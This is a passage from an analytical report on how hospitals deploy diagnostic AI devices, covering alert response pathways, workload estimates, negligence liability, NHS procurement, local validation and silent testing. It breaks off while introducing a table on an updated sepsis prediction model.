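The most frequent suggestion is to hold sessions without the device. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular work or simulation with it switched off, and Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, in another letter in the same correspondence, propose such sessions for trainees. None of them tested the idea. The Polish endoscopists did 47% of their colonoscopies unaided in the second period, so if their skill really declined, that much unaided work did not prevent it, and a weekly session would be unlikely to help. If their results fell for some other reason, a hospital may not need the sessions.

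Unaided sessions may also be worse for patients. With the device, the inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists found polyps of at least 5 mm in about 8 more patients per 100. When a device helps that much, simulation or stored cases are a better way to practise. An imaging department can also use second reading, which gives clinicians practice without withholding the output from anyone.

Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to audit aided and unaided performance separately, but individual clinicians may do too few unaided procedures for an audit to reveal a decline. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in one endoscopist's detection rate from 28% to 22%, a hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies before the fall and another 820 after it. The Polish endoscopists averaged 34 unaided procedures each in the second period. Over 34 procedures, an endoscopist whose true rate is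 22% could easily record anything from 8% to 36%.

A hospital can detect a moderate decline across a whole department much sooner than in one person. It should start measuring performance before the device arrives, because it can't recover that baseline later. It should also record withdrawal time and the reason for each examination. Those records would have settled some of the arguments about the Polish colonoscopy study. In breast screening, where cancers are rare, testing readers on stored mammograms with known outcomes would give an answer faster, although people may read more carefully when they know they are being tested.

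Proposals for trainees differ. Pedersen and colleagues would give the device to trainees and early-career endoscopists first because they gain the most from it. Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that trainees will learn to look for the device's marks instead of for polyps, and they want formal assessments and teaching on types of growth that devices may detect poorly. A hospital could combine these proposals by requiring a minimum number of unaided cases before trainees use the device and an unaided assessment before they work independently. This precaution is sensible, but no trial has shown what the minimum should be.

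### Cover for days when the device fails

The computer scientist Catherine Menon points out in the Science Media Centre reactions that a cyber-attack or a fault in the hospital's computer systems can stop devices from working. None of the deskilling studies tested a real outage, so hospitals have to rely largely on calculations to plan for one.

The number of staff a hospital needs when the device is down depends on how much reading the device has replaced. In MASAI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings with the device. A programme that had reduced its staff to match would need almost 80% more readings on a day when the device was down. Screening mammograms can usually wait a few days, so the programme could hold them and pay for extra sessions later. In the rule-out example, the clinician would have to read 10,000 cases instead of 1,080, and no rota could cover that for long. The hospital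 would need an agreement with another reading service, or a limit on how long cases may wait before it stops booking new patients.

Emergency services have less time but often need fewer extra staff. If a triage device fails, radiologists still read every scan. The immediate danger is that nobody notices the failure, because a stroke team that receives no alerts may assume there are no strokes. The hospital needs an automatic warning when the device stops processing scans, and a named person to tell the team to go back to checking the list themselves. It can rehearse this by switching the device off for a planned shift with extra staff and timing how long urgent scans wait.

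## Who acts on the output, and how quickly?

A hospital needs a warning when alerts stop arriving, and it also needs a written rule for handling those that do arrive. This rule, the response pathway, specifies who receives an output, what they must do, by when, and what happens if they disagree.

In *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, Ngwu (2026) argues that, besides the recipient and the threshold, such a pathway should specify which actions the output permits, what the recipient must confirm before treating, when to escalate or stand down, when to give a reason for overriding the output, and how responsibility passes between teams. This is one author's untested proposal, but it includes a useful rule for delaying deployment if the hospital can't say who receives the output, lacks capacity for the confirmatory test, or can't act in time.

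### A brain haemorrhage flagged at night

Suppose a hospital runs a device on its emergency head CT scans. At night one radiologist reads from home, and the nearest neurosurgeons are in another city. The pathway might look like this, though each hospital would have to set the times from its own staffing:

| What the pathway states | Rule for a head CT flagged at night |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The score reaches the threshold that the hospital has approved for adult emergency head scans |
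| Recipient | The on-call radiologist, by phone alert. The emergency doctor gets a message that the scan is awaiting an urgent reading |
| Time limit | The radiologist acknowledges within 5 minutes and phones the emergency doctor with a result within 15 |
| Permitted before the reading | The emergency doctor may hold clot-dissolving and blood-thinning drugs and re-examine the patient |
| Only after the reading | Reversing blood thinners, transferring the patient, telling the family that there is a bleed |
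| If nobody responds | At 5 minutes the system calls a second radiologist. At 10 minutes the emergency doctor phones an outside reading service |
| Shift change | The alert stays with the outgoing radiologist until a named colleague accepts it |
| Disagreement | A radiologist who sees no bleed records why. If the emergency doctor still suspects one, a second radiologist reads the scan before anyone gives a clot-dissolving drug |
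| Closure | The emergency doctor confirms receipt of the result |

The rule about holding drugs matters most. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes a hypothetical patient with a suspected stroke, in whom a device flags a bleed that the radiologist misses. Doctors give a clot-dissolving drug, which worsens the bleeding and causes irreversible injury. Holding the drug would have prevented this. But most strokes come from a clot, and those patients need the drug quickly, so the emergency doctor can reasonably hold it for 15 minutes but not until morning.

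Staff also need to know that a scan without a flag can still show a bleed. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, a prospective study at several centres, the device had a sensitivity of 95.9% for bleeding inside the skull, so it missed about one bleed in 24. The lack of a flag is therefore not enough reason for the emergency doctor to use the drug before a radiologist has read the scan.

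### Who should receive the alert?

A radiologist can open the scan, compare it with earlier ones and dismiss a false alarm before anyone acts on it, but can't treat the patient and may be in the middle of another case. Any time saved is lost if the result then waits for the treating doctor, much as earlier reporting in LungIMPACT did not lead to earlier diagnosis. The radiologist is responsible for the reading and the treating doctor for what follows, so the pathway has to require contact between them. The rule that the emergency doctor confirms receipt serves this purpose.

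Sending the flag straight to the treating doctor, before any report exists, is faster. That doctor also has information that the device lacks, such as that the patient fell downstairs an hour ago. But a doctor with little training in reading head scans can't easily tell a true flag from a false one, and may treat the flag as a diagnosis. The doctor who receives the flag is responsible for the result until a radiologist has read the scan, and should have a phone number that somebody will answer.

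Alerts to a specialist team's phones work best when the team can start treatment itself, as with the stroke alerts that shortened the time to clot removal. But when several people receive the same message, each may assume that another is dealing with it. One named person per shift should have to accept or decline the patient, and the treating doctor should remain responsible until someone accepts. False alarms are also more disruptive when alerts go to a whole team, because each one interrupts several people.

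A nurse or technician is often the person closest to the patient. A ward nurse can take a blood pressure and temperature within minutes of a sepsis alert, and a radiographer who has just done a scan can keep the patient in the department while a radiologist looks at it. Neither can usually make the diagnosis or start the main treatment, so they have to call a doctor, who may be busy or unconvinced. The doctor becomes responsible for the result only once the call gets through. The pathway should therefore allow the nurse to contact someone more senior if the doctor doesn't respond, and specify whom to call.

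Less urgent outputs don't need to interrupt anyone. For a heart tracing that suggests weak pumping, Ngwu would send the output to the clinician who ordered the tracing or to a designated team that manages results. A team can work through a list each day, so a result doesn't go unread because one person is on leave.

### Evidence from sepsis alerts and heart tracings

Most imaging studies measure whether the output was right. Studies of sepsis alerts provide some evidence on what happens after a correct alert. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients need antibiotics quickly. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) monitors patients' records and prompts a clinician to confirm or dismiss each alert. In 2022, Adams, Henry and colleagues reported on patients with sepsis at five US hospitals whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. Those whose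 clinician confirmed the alert within three hours were less likely to die in hospital than the rest.

The prediction had been correct for all of these patients, so differences in accuracy can't explain the gap. But nobody randomised the speed of the response. Clinicians on well-staffed wards may confirm alerts faster, and their patients would do better anyway. Clinicians may also respond fastest to the sickest patients, which would instead make the benefit look smaller than it is. Every patient in the comparison had an alert, so the result also can't show whether having the system is better than not having it.

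Randomised trials of heart tracings avoid this problem. A device can detect signs in an ordinary electrocardiogram (ECG) that the heart is pumping out too little of its blood with each beat, and doctors confirm the condition with an ultrasound scan. Ngwu cites a pragmatic evaluation in routine primary care, where showing clinicians this output led them to find more patients with the condition. That increase depended on someone ordering the ultrasound. In a randomised trial in Taiwan by Lin and colleagues (2024), a device warned doctors about hospital patients whose tracings suggested a high risk of dying, and fewer patients died within 90 days when doctors received the warnings. Such a warning doesn't include a diagnosis or a treatment, so any benefit must have come from what the doctors did next.

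Ultrasound capacity also limits how many alerts a service can handle. Suppose a clinic records 100 tracings a day and the device has 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity. If 10% of patients have a weak heart, the device sends 22 patients for ultrasound, of whom 8.5 have the condition. If only 2% have it, the device still sends 16 or 17, of whom fewer than two have it. Finding each case then takes almost ten ultrasounds rather than between two and three. Ngwu warns that, for this reason, a threshold acceptable among referred patients could overwhelm the ultrasound service if used in primary care.

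### How many alerts will there be each day?

A hospital can estimate the workload before it buys anything:

alerts per day = cases per day × [prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)]

For head scans, the prospective study gives a sensitivity of 95.9% and a specificity of 87.35%. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* gives a realistic prevalence of bleeds, 4.5% (176 of 3,902 emergency scans). The table applies these figures to a department that does 40 head scans a day. It also covers a 30-patient ward with a sepsis device. For the ward, we assume that 2% of patients develop sepsis on any given day and that the device has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity over the day.

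| Per day | Emergency head scans | Sepsis on a ward |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 40 | 30 |
| Ill patients | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Correct alerts | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| False alerts | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| All alerts | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 26% | 14% |
| Staff time at 10 minutes each | 66 minutes | 34 minutes |

An hour a day is manageable for an emergency department, but the alerts don't arrive evenly. If a third of the scans happen at night, the radiologist at home gets about two alerts on an average night. If they arrive at random, there will be five or more on roughly one night in 14. Those are the nights when nobody answers within 5 minutes, so the hospital should plan cover from a second radiologist for them rather than for the average night.

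The ward figures depend on whether the manufacturer measures specificity per day or per reading. Suppose the device scores every patient hourly, with a specificity of 99% per reading. The 29 or so healthy patients then produce about seven false alerts a day, more than twice as many as in the table, which uses a specificity of 90% over a day. The same few patients will probably cause most of these alerts, for example because they always have a fast pulse. The hospital can let nurses silence repeat alerts for some hours after a doctor has examined the patient, unless the score rises further.

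If staff cannot answer all the alerts, the hospital can raise the threshold and accept more missed cases, or add staff. Tuberculosis programmes already treat this as a management decision. In countries where the disease is common, software scores chest X-rays to decide who needs a laboratory test. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues, 2026), the World Health Organization advises programmes to choose a target sensitivity and then find the threshold that achieves it on local patients. A short local study also shows how many laboratory tests that threshold will generate. A hospital could estimate demand for ultrasounds, CT appointments or a night radiologist's time in the same way.

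### Keeping a record of disagreements

False alarms will cause most disagreements between the clinician and the device. In the example, the radiologist dismisses about five flags a day, and filling in a long form for each would soon lead to careless entries. Ngwu suggests matching the documentation to the clinical risk, leaving the decision with the clinician, and making high-risk disagreements visible for review. For a head scan, one line such as "calcification, unchanged since 2023" would usually be enough, if the system also stores the output, the threshold, the software version and the time.

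Reviewing these disagreements can find missed disease. In the comparison of three algorithms, experts adjudicated all 385 scans on which at least one radiologist or algorithm had reported a bleed. At least one algorithm had flagged 24 bleeds that the first radiologist missed. The second radiologist found 16 of these and missed the other eight. In the prospective study, the device flagged all 12 bleeds that the radiologists missed, and the radiologists found all 45 that the device missed. If the radiologists could see the device's output when they made those 12 errors, as the study's title suggests, they overrode 12 correct flags.

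The work needed to find one missed bleed differs greatly between the two studies. The radiologists in the prospective study missed about 1% of bleeds. At that rate, the department in the example would overlook one flagged bleed every seven weeks and would review nearly 250 dismissed flags to find it. The first radiologist in the other study missed at least 14%, which would mean about 20 reviews per bleed. The estimate of 20 is optimistic because it counts bleeds flagged by any of three algorithms, and a hospital will normally run one. A department could review every dismissed flag for three months to work out its own figure, then decide whether to keep reviewing all of them or only a sample.

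The log never contains disease that both the clinician and the device missed, so a department can't use it to calculate their combined sensitivity.

### When the clinician is wrong, or the device is

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts, published a statement on how the law of England and Wales applies to harm involving AI. The law firm Clyde & Co analyses what the statement means for clinical negligence in *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). It expects the courts to keep using the existing Bolam test. Under this test, a clinician has met the standard of care if a responsible body of professional opinion would support what they did and, since the later case of Bolitho, if that opinion withstands logical analysis.

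If a radiologist overrides a correct flag, the flag shows that software could detect the bleed, but it doesn't prove negligence, because about three-quarters of the flags in the example are false and a competent radiologist has to dismiss them. The court would want expert evidence on whether a reasonable radiologist would have dismissed this one. A note made at the time would help the defence if it gave a sound reason. The patient's case would be stronger if the radiologist had written nothing or hadn't understood what the device could do.

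If the radiologist instead follows a wrong output, the patient may find it harder to win a claim. Clyde & Co points out that a clinician who reasonably relied on the device has not breached a duty, so the claim against them fails. The patient could still argue that the NHS trust chose an unsuitable device or failed to train its staff. The trust owes patients a duty of care that it can't delegate, and it is unlikely to escape liability by blaming a defective device.

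A claim against the manufacturer is possible but uncertain. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products, but it is doubtful whether software alone counts as one. A scanner with the algorithm built in might count, so two patients harmed by the same error could have different rights depending on how the hospital bought the software. The Law Commission plans to consult on the definition of a product. There may also be a claim in negligence. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) reports the taskforce's view that a developer may owe a duty if it knew or should have known that its software's output was likely to contain harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to detect.

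The statement also covers radiologists who don't use a device at all. If the device is good at finding tumours and there is no logical reason not to use it, a patient whose tumour was missed might sue because it wasn't used. The patient would have to show what would probably have happened if the device had been used, which is difficult if nobody can reproduce the output of the version on sale at the time.

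NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS, says patients are far more likely to sue the NHS organisation that treated them than the tool's developer. It advises trusts to record which version of each tool was in use and when, along with any reasons for following or overriding a recommendation. It also says clinicians should check an output before basing a decision on it. Its cover still applies if staff use AI outside approved processes while treating NHS patients in the course of their work, but it doesn't pay to defend criminal charges of gross negligence.

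### What mock jurors made of it

In the United States, juries decide many malpractice cases, and researchers have tested how members of the public judge a radiologist who missed something a device had found. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people read about a radiologist who missed either a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. The investigators randomised participants to five versions of the story (Medicine@Brown, 2025). One didn't mention AI, and the others varied whether a device had detected the abnormality and what else participants learned about the device.

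AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants blamed the radiologist more when the device had found the missed abnormality, but that telling them how often the device was wrong reduced this effect. This is sensible, since a missed flag looks much less damning to someone who knows that most flags are false. A hospital that measures its own false alarm rate would have the figure ready if it had to defend a radiologist.

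A second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, varied when the radiologist read the scan. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that the device had flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan only once, after the flag, and in the other, both before and after seeing the output. Nearly 75% of participants given the single-reading version thought that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% of those given the two-reading version. If the two groups were about equal in size, the true difference is probably between 11 and 33 percentage points.

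The radiologist who read twice had an independent first look and an extra look, so we can't tell from the experiment which of these impressed people. We also can't tell whether patients would be safer. In the Milan experiment on mammograms, radiologists followed wrong recommendations almost as often when they had decided first as when they had not. A hospital could therefore reduce its legal risk with a second reading without reducing the number of missed bleeds by much.

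A radiologist can hardly give a flagged emergency scan an unprompted first reading, because the alert is the reason they opened it. The hospital could hide the location of the suspected bleed until the radiologist has recorded a first impression, and require another look if that impression is "no bleed". In the example, this means only about five extra looks a day.

These experiments exaggerate how much the order of reading would affect a real verdict. Participants read a short summary, already knew that the radiologist was wrong, and heard no experts or opposing lawyers. In England, a judge decides clinical negligence claims without a jury. But hindsight affects real cases too. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who wrote that jurors find it hard to excuse a radiologist for missing an abnormality once someone has shown it to them. A device's mark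 stays on the stored image, where it shows jurors the abnormality.

The two radiologists in the aneurysm study who felt compelled to follow up marked findings therefore had some reason for their legal worries. Grayson Baird, a co-author of the *Nature Health* study, told Penn State that disagreeing with AI and being wrong "will be used against you". If the radiologist in the example ordered a repeat CT for every false flag, the hospital would do almost five extra scans a day to protect its staff.

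### Do people in Britain think the law is adequate?

*National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026) summarises 761 responses to a consultation by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's medical device regulator. In each group of respondents, between 77% and 88% thought the law on liability was insufficient or had gaps. Respondents chose to take part, so these figures don't represent the public as a whole.

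The combined figure also masks large differences between groups. Among patients and the public, 75% called existing laws unfit for AI, as did about half of healthcare professionals and provider organisations. In industry, 62% chose the milder answer that existing laws work in most cases but leave some uncertainty. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports a similar conclusion from the taskforce, that English law can largely deal with AI-related harm without a special regime.

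Both sides may be right, because they are probably answering different questions. Lawyers want to know whether a court could reach a decision under existing rules, and it usually could. But if a clinician reasonably followed a wrong output, the court might decide that the clinician owes the patient nothing, leaving the patient with an uncertain claim against the software company. The patient could fairly consider that law clear but inadequate. Respondents disagreed about whether the clinician, the provider or the manufacturer should be liable, though many wanted them to share liability according to their roles.

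### What patients are told, and when

Henrietta Hughes, the Patient Safety Commissioner for England, said in Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* that patients want to know when AI is used in their care. She said they also want clear accountability, and want AI to support clinicians instead of replacing them. In the MHRA's consultation, 83% of patients and members of the public thought the present transparency rules were insufficient. Professionals also cared about transparency, but wanted the explanation to be proportionate.

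A hospital can give general information before the examination, in the appointment letter or on a notice in the waiting room. NHS Resolution expects trusts to have transparency notices and to notify patients where the law requires it. If the trust relies on consent as its legal basis for using the tool, staff must record it in the patient's file. Someone who arrives unconscious with a head injury can't read a notice, so staff would have to tell the patient or family afterwards.

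Ngwu recommends that the pathway specify what staff tell patients when an output leads to a test, a referral or a discussion of treatment. Before the radiologist has read the scan, staff can truthfully say that it needs an urgent look. If a nurse instead tells the family that the computer has found a bleed, there is about a 74% chance, in the example, that there isn't one. After the reading, staff can give the radiologist's conclusion and mention the device if it changed what happened.

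When a device issues results without a clinician, patients need to know beforehand, because they may assume that a doctor has looked. They should also know how to ask for a doctor's review and which symptoms mean they should return despite a normal result. If a clinician dismissed a flag that turned out to be correct, the hospital should tell the patient. Respondents to the MHRA's consultation asked for clearer communication when things go wrong, and the disagreement log will contain evidence of the dismissal in any case.

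## How does a hospital choose a position and test it?

A hospital must choose where the device's output will enter the pathway before writing the rules on recipients and time limits. In Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026), the health services researcher Angus Ramsay advises NHS leaders to start with the problem, though it is easy to buy a device first and then look for a use for it. Starting with the problem means naming the clinical problem, measuring each step of the pathway and finding the step that limits the result. The hospital then checks the device's intended purpose, chooses a position and a threshold, and decides in advance what would count as failure.

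### One department's numbers

Suppose a department takes 25,000 chest X-rays a year for GPs, and 150 of the patients have lung cancer, about the same share as in LungIMPACT. The department defines its problem as people with lung cancer waiting too long for a diagnosis. If it had defined the problem as slow reporting, it would have chosen a triage device before measuring anything.

The department takes the date of each step from its records for the 120 patients whose X-ray report raised a suspicion of cancer. It uses average times rather than medians because the averages for the steps add up to the average total time.

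| Step | Average time |
|---|---|
| X-ray to report | 2 days |
| Report to CT request | 3 days |
| CT request to scan | 15 days |
| Scan to CT report | 2 days |
| CT report to diagnosis | 20 days |
| Whole pathway | 42 days |

The hospital also needs an error rate. The reports on the other 30 patients raised no suspicion, and these patients waited about 70 days longer for a diagnosis. The delay was similar in LungIMPACT for cancers that the device had marked and the reader had dismissed. When two radiologists look at the 30 X-rays again, they can see the cancer on 15. That probably overstates how many the first readers could have caught, since a cancer is easier to see when you know it is there.

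The longest wait the imaging department controls is for a CT scan. The department does 60 chest scans a week and receives about 60 requests, so the queue behind the 15-day wait stays at about 130 people. A single batch of 86 extra scans would cut the wait to five days.

The department can compare that with two uses of a device. Triage might bring reports forward by 13 hours, as in LungIMPACT. Alternatively, the device could check the 24,000 X-rays a year that a reader has reported as not suspicious and send those above its threshold to a second radiologist. We assume the second radiologist spends two minutes on each and requests a CT for one in ten. With a high threshold, the device flags 720 X-rays and the second radiologist finds 8 of the missed cancers. Lowering the threshold raises those numbers to 4,800 and 11.

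| Option | Patients with cancer who gain | Days gained by each | Total days gained per year | Extra CT scans | Extra reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 120 | 0.5 at most | 65 at most | None | None |
| Second check, high threshold | 8 | 70 | 560 | 72 a year | 24 hours |
| Second check, low threshold | 11 | 70 | 770 | 480 a year | 160 hours |
| Shorter CT queue, no device | 120 | 10 | 1,200 | 86, once | None |

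The best option is to clear the CT queue, which doesn't involve a device. The department should do this first, though the queue will return if requests outgrow the number of slots. The second check at the high threshold is also worthwhile, provided the department adds 72 CT slots a year. Lowering the threshold would find three more cancers but require 408 more scans. Without extra slots, the low threshold's 480 requests would lengthen the CT queue by eight weeks within a year, including for patients with obvious cancers.

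Triage would look much better in another department where reports take ten days, or where the hospital can offer a same-day CT to anyone with a suspicious X-ray, as in radioX.

The department then checks whether the device's intended purpose covers the planned use. If it doesn't, for example because the manufacturer has certification only for triage or only for patients in hospital, the department needs another device or another position.

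Finally, the department writes down which results would make it withdraw the device. It could, for example, withdraw a second check that finds fewer than three cancers in its first year. This rule would seldom be wrong, because a device that averages 8 cancers a year will find fewer than three in only about 1.4% of years, and one that averages one a year will find three or more in about 8% of years. The department could also set limits that it can check sooner, such as more than 25 flags in a week or a CT wait of more than seven days. It should agree on these limits before the launch, because people who have spent a year installing a device will be inclined to explain away a poor result.

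### How NHS imaging networks decided

The best account of how hospitals make this decision is *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025), a study led by University College London. It covers the AI Diagnostic Fund, through which NHS England paid £21 million for chest-imaging software in 66 trusts. The trusts bought the software through 12 imaging networks, regional groups that coordinate scanning and reporting. The team did 51 interviews, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and read 166 documents from ten of the networks.

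Each network convened a panel, usually of radiologists, radiographers, chest doctors and IT staff, to score the four to nine bids it received. Sixteen suppliers competed across the ten networks, and two won contracts. Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease*, report that quality counted for 40% to 80% of the score and price for 20% to 50%.

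The panels judged the bids mostly from written documents. Some members told interviewers that the documents were too long and technical, and that they didn't know enough to tell the bids apart. Suppliers had done little to tailor their plans to local computer systems, and panel members thought a demonstration on those systems would have helped. Trusts tested the software on their own stored images only after they had signed contracts, when it was harder to act on a poor result.

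Some networks started from a measured problem. Those whose trusts had long waiting lists wanted prioritisation, and those with many safety incidents involving misplaced feeding tubes wanted software that detects misplaced tubes. Eight of the ten networks planned to use prioritisation. Neither paper shows that the networks first checked whether reporting was the step delaying diagnosis, and the LungIMPACT results came out only after most networks had gone live.

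NHS England had expected contracts by November 2023 and the first clinical use a month later. The three networks the team studied most closely signed contracts in March, May and September 2024, and their trusts went live between July 2024 and January 2025. By June 2025, 43 of the 66 trusts were using the software.

Much of the delay came from procurement and IT work that had little to do with AI. Losing suppliers disputed the decisions, some through legal challenges. The networks had no authority to sign contracts for their trusts, so either one trust led the contracting or each signed separately. Staff had to connect the software to each trust's image archive and radiology information system, which holds requests and reports. One network had already standardised its systems, so it did much of this work only once. Another moved its trusts to a shared archive first, which may help with later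 purchases but delayed this one.

Trusts also had their own safety and data-protection forms, and many would not or could not process another trust's version. Some approval committees met infrequently. In one trust, the clinical safety officer joined an extended project meeting to go through the hazards, which sped up approval. Interviewees said a dedicated project manager made an important difference, and where there was none, clinicians often did the job on top of their own work.

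### What staff did differently

The two main changes to the workflow were that the software sorted the worklist (into "critical", "high" and "standard" in one network) and that readers could open its findings after finishing their own report. Suppliers trained "super users", who then trained their colleagues. The trainers stressed that staff should read the image first and that their own interpretation took precedence over the software's.

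Those two changes conflict, because the label "critical" reveals part of the algorithm's result. For prioritised X-rays, the first human assessment was therefore not independent, although the networks described their arrangement as a human assessment followed by a check. A hospital that wants both changes could have someone else sort the list and show the reader only the next case, though the reader might still guess why that case came first.

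One trust could not control which individual users saw the output, so it kept a log of who had completed the training. Staff recognised that this would be much harder to manage safely in an emergency department, where more people look at images and staff change often. In one network, all clinical staff, including nurse practitioners, could see the output.

Timing can also change a device's position without anyone deciding to change it. Suppose one tool returns its result for lung nodules in one minute, and another takes six minutes to check for fractures. A radiologist who opens the X-ray after two minutes and signs the report after five has concurrent reading for nodules but no help with fractures. Some devices return their findings as an extra image in the archive, while others open a separate window. If the fracture result arrives in a window that the radiologist has closed, nobody may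 see it.

Separate software also lets readers choose when to use a device, as the radiologists in PRAIM did. A hospital can find out which position the device has in practice by recording when the image and the output arrived, and when the reader opened the case and signed the report. If the hospital wants the device used for second reading, it can withhold the output until the reader has saved a draft.

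There is little comparable evidence from elsewhere. Ramsay and colleagues reviewed 114 studies of AI in diagnostic radiology from around the world. Only six evaluated how hospitals had put it into use, and none of these covered how they had bought it.

### Testing on the hospital's own patients

A manufacturer's accuracy figures come from other hospitals' patients and scanners. The cheapest way to check them is to run the device on the hospital's own stored images whose outcomes are already known. The number of ill patients needed to estimate sensitivity is

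n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected sensitivity, d is the margin of error, and 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval. For a sensitivity of 90%, the numbers are:

| Margin of error | Ill patients needed | Examinations in a row, 2% ill | Examinations in a row, 0.6% ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 35 | 1,750 | 5,800 |
| 5 points | 138 | 6,900 | 23,000 |
| 3 points | 384 | 19,200 | 64,000 |
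| 2 points | 864 | 43,200 | 144,000 |

At a prevalence of 0.6%, roughly the rate of lung cancer in the example, estimating sensitivity to within 5 points takes about 23,000 X-rays, almost a year's worth. The department can reduce this to about 1,000 by using the last 138 patients with lung cancer and a random sample of 864 without it, which is enough to estimate a specificity of 90% to within 2 points. Because one patient in seven in this set has cancer, the department has to recalculate the positive predictive value with the formula and its real prevalence.

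The 138 cancers must include some that the original reader missed, which the department can find by matching its X-rays to the cancer registry. If it uses only cancers named in reports, it tests the device only on cancers that readers already found. It would also need about 138 cancers in each group of patients for whom it wants a separate figure. If a tenth of the cancers are in patients with scarred lungs, the department would need nine years of records to judge the device as precisely for that group.

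Testing a device for rule-out requires far more cases, because the acceptable miss rate is so low. If a device misses none of n ill patients, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). A device that misses none of 3,000 patients with cancer could therefore still have a miss rate of 0.1%. The department sees 150 lung cancers a year, so it would need 20 years to collect 3,000. A perfect result on one year's cancers would only show that the miss rate is probably below 2%. No single hospital of this size can confirm that a device misses almost nothing, so it has to rely on pooled results from many hospitals.

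### Silent mode

Stored images can differ from the images a device receives in daily use. In silent mode, the hospital runs the device on live cases and hides its output from those who treat the patients. *The silent trial* describes such a test of a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. The model's AUC was 0.90 in development but fell to 0.50 in silent mode, no better than guessing. The investigators found that the infants' ages and the side of the obstructed kidney were distributed differently than in development, and that the image format had changed. After they corrected for this, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further sets of silent cases.

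How long silent mode should last depends on what the hospital wants to learn. In four weeks, the department in the example takes about 1,900 X-rays. At the high threshold, it would expect about 55 flags for the second radiologist, enough to estimate the workload to within about 25%. It would also learn how many X-rays the device rejects and how long results take to arrive. But only 11 or 12 of the patients X-rayed would have lung cancer, so the estimate of sensitivity would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, and most of those cancers would be diagnosed after the four weeks ended.

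Some teams wait much longer. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent test, at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, of a model that predicts how long children will stay. The test covered 1,052 admissions over six months, and the investigators grouped the results by month, which would reveal a gradual decline in performance.

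The hospital can also deliberately look for failures. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends testing with difficult inputs at this stage, such as images distorted by metal implants or images of anatomy unlike that in the training data. For chest X-rays, the department could use images from patients with pacemakers, severe scoliosis or a removed lung.

In silent mode, the device will sometimes flag a cancer that the reader missed. The hospital should decide beforehand who checks these cases. A radiologist who isn't treating the patients could review the disagreements every week and contact the GP about any real finding. This makes the test less clean because it changes the care of a few patients, but it avoids leaving a visible cancer unreported.

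A good result in silent mode shows that the device works on local patients, but not that they will benefit, because nobody acts on the output. *AI as an intervention* recommends measuring something close to the outcome of interest at this stage and leaving effects on patients to a trial. There is also no formal guidance on silent testing, and investigators use different terms and report different things, according to a review by Tikhomirov and colleagues cited in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a scoping review. If a device has "passed silent testing" elsewhere, a hospital should ask how many ill patients the test included.

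### Limited launch and full launch

Hospitals next show the output to a few people. Several NHS trusts let their super users try the software before the rest of the staff. This finds practical faults quickly, but super users are probably keener and better trained than their colleagues, so their results may overstate how well the device will work for everyone else.

The department could instead turn the device on for all its readers on alternate weekdays, as LungIMPACT did, and compare those days with the days when it is off. In three months, the second radiologist would review about 180 flags with daily use, or about 90 with alternate-day use. That is enough to see whether each flag takes two minutes or five to review, and whether CT requests are closer to one in ten or one in four. It isn't enough to measure the benefit, because the second check would find only one cancer in that time. The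 department therefore has to decide on full launch using the workload, the stored-image test and evidence from larger studies.

After full launch, a hospital has no comparison group unless it keeps some days or sites without the device. A hospital with any doubt about the benefit would be wise to keep alternating days with and without the device for a year.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have sometimes skipped all of these stages. In 2018 Epic, which supplies electronic records systems to many US hospitals, released a model that scored patients for their risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital and published the results in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. The AUC was 0.63. The model missed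 two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts on 18% of all hospital stays.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in outside tests ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across hospitals. One possible reason for the poor results is that the model used antibiotic orders to calculate the score. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so the score would rise too late to help.

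Epic released a second version in November 2022, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, and this version trains on each hospital's own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, and it did better than the first version at all four. The table shows its results with the threshold at each site set to give 60% sensitivity. The bottom row is calculated from their figures.

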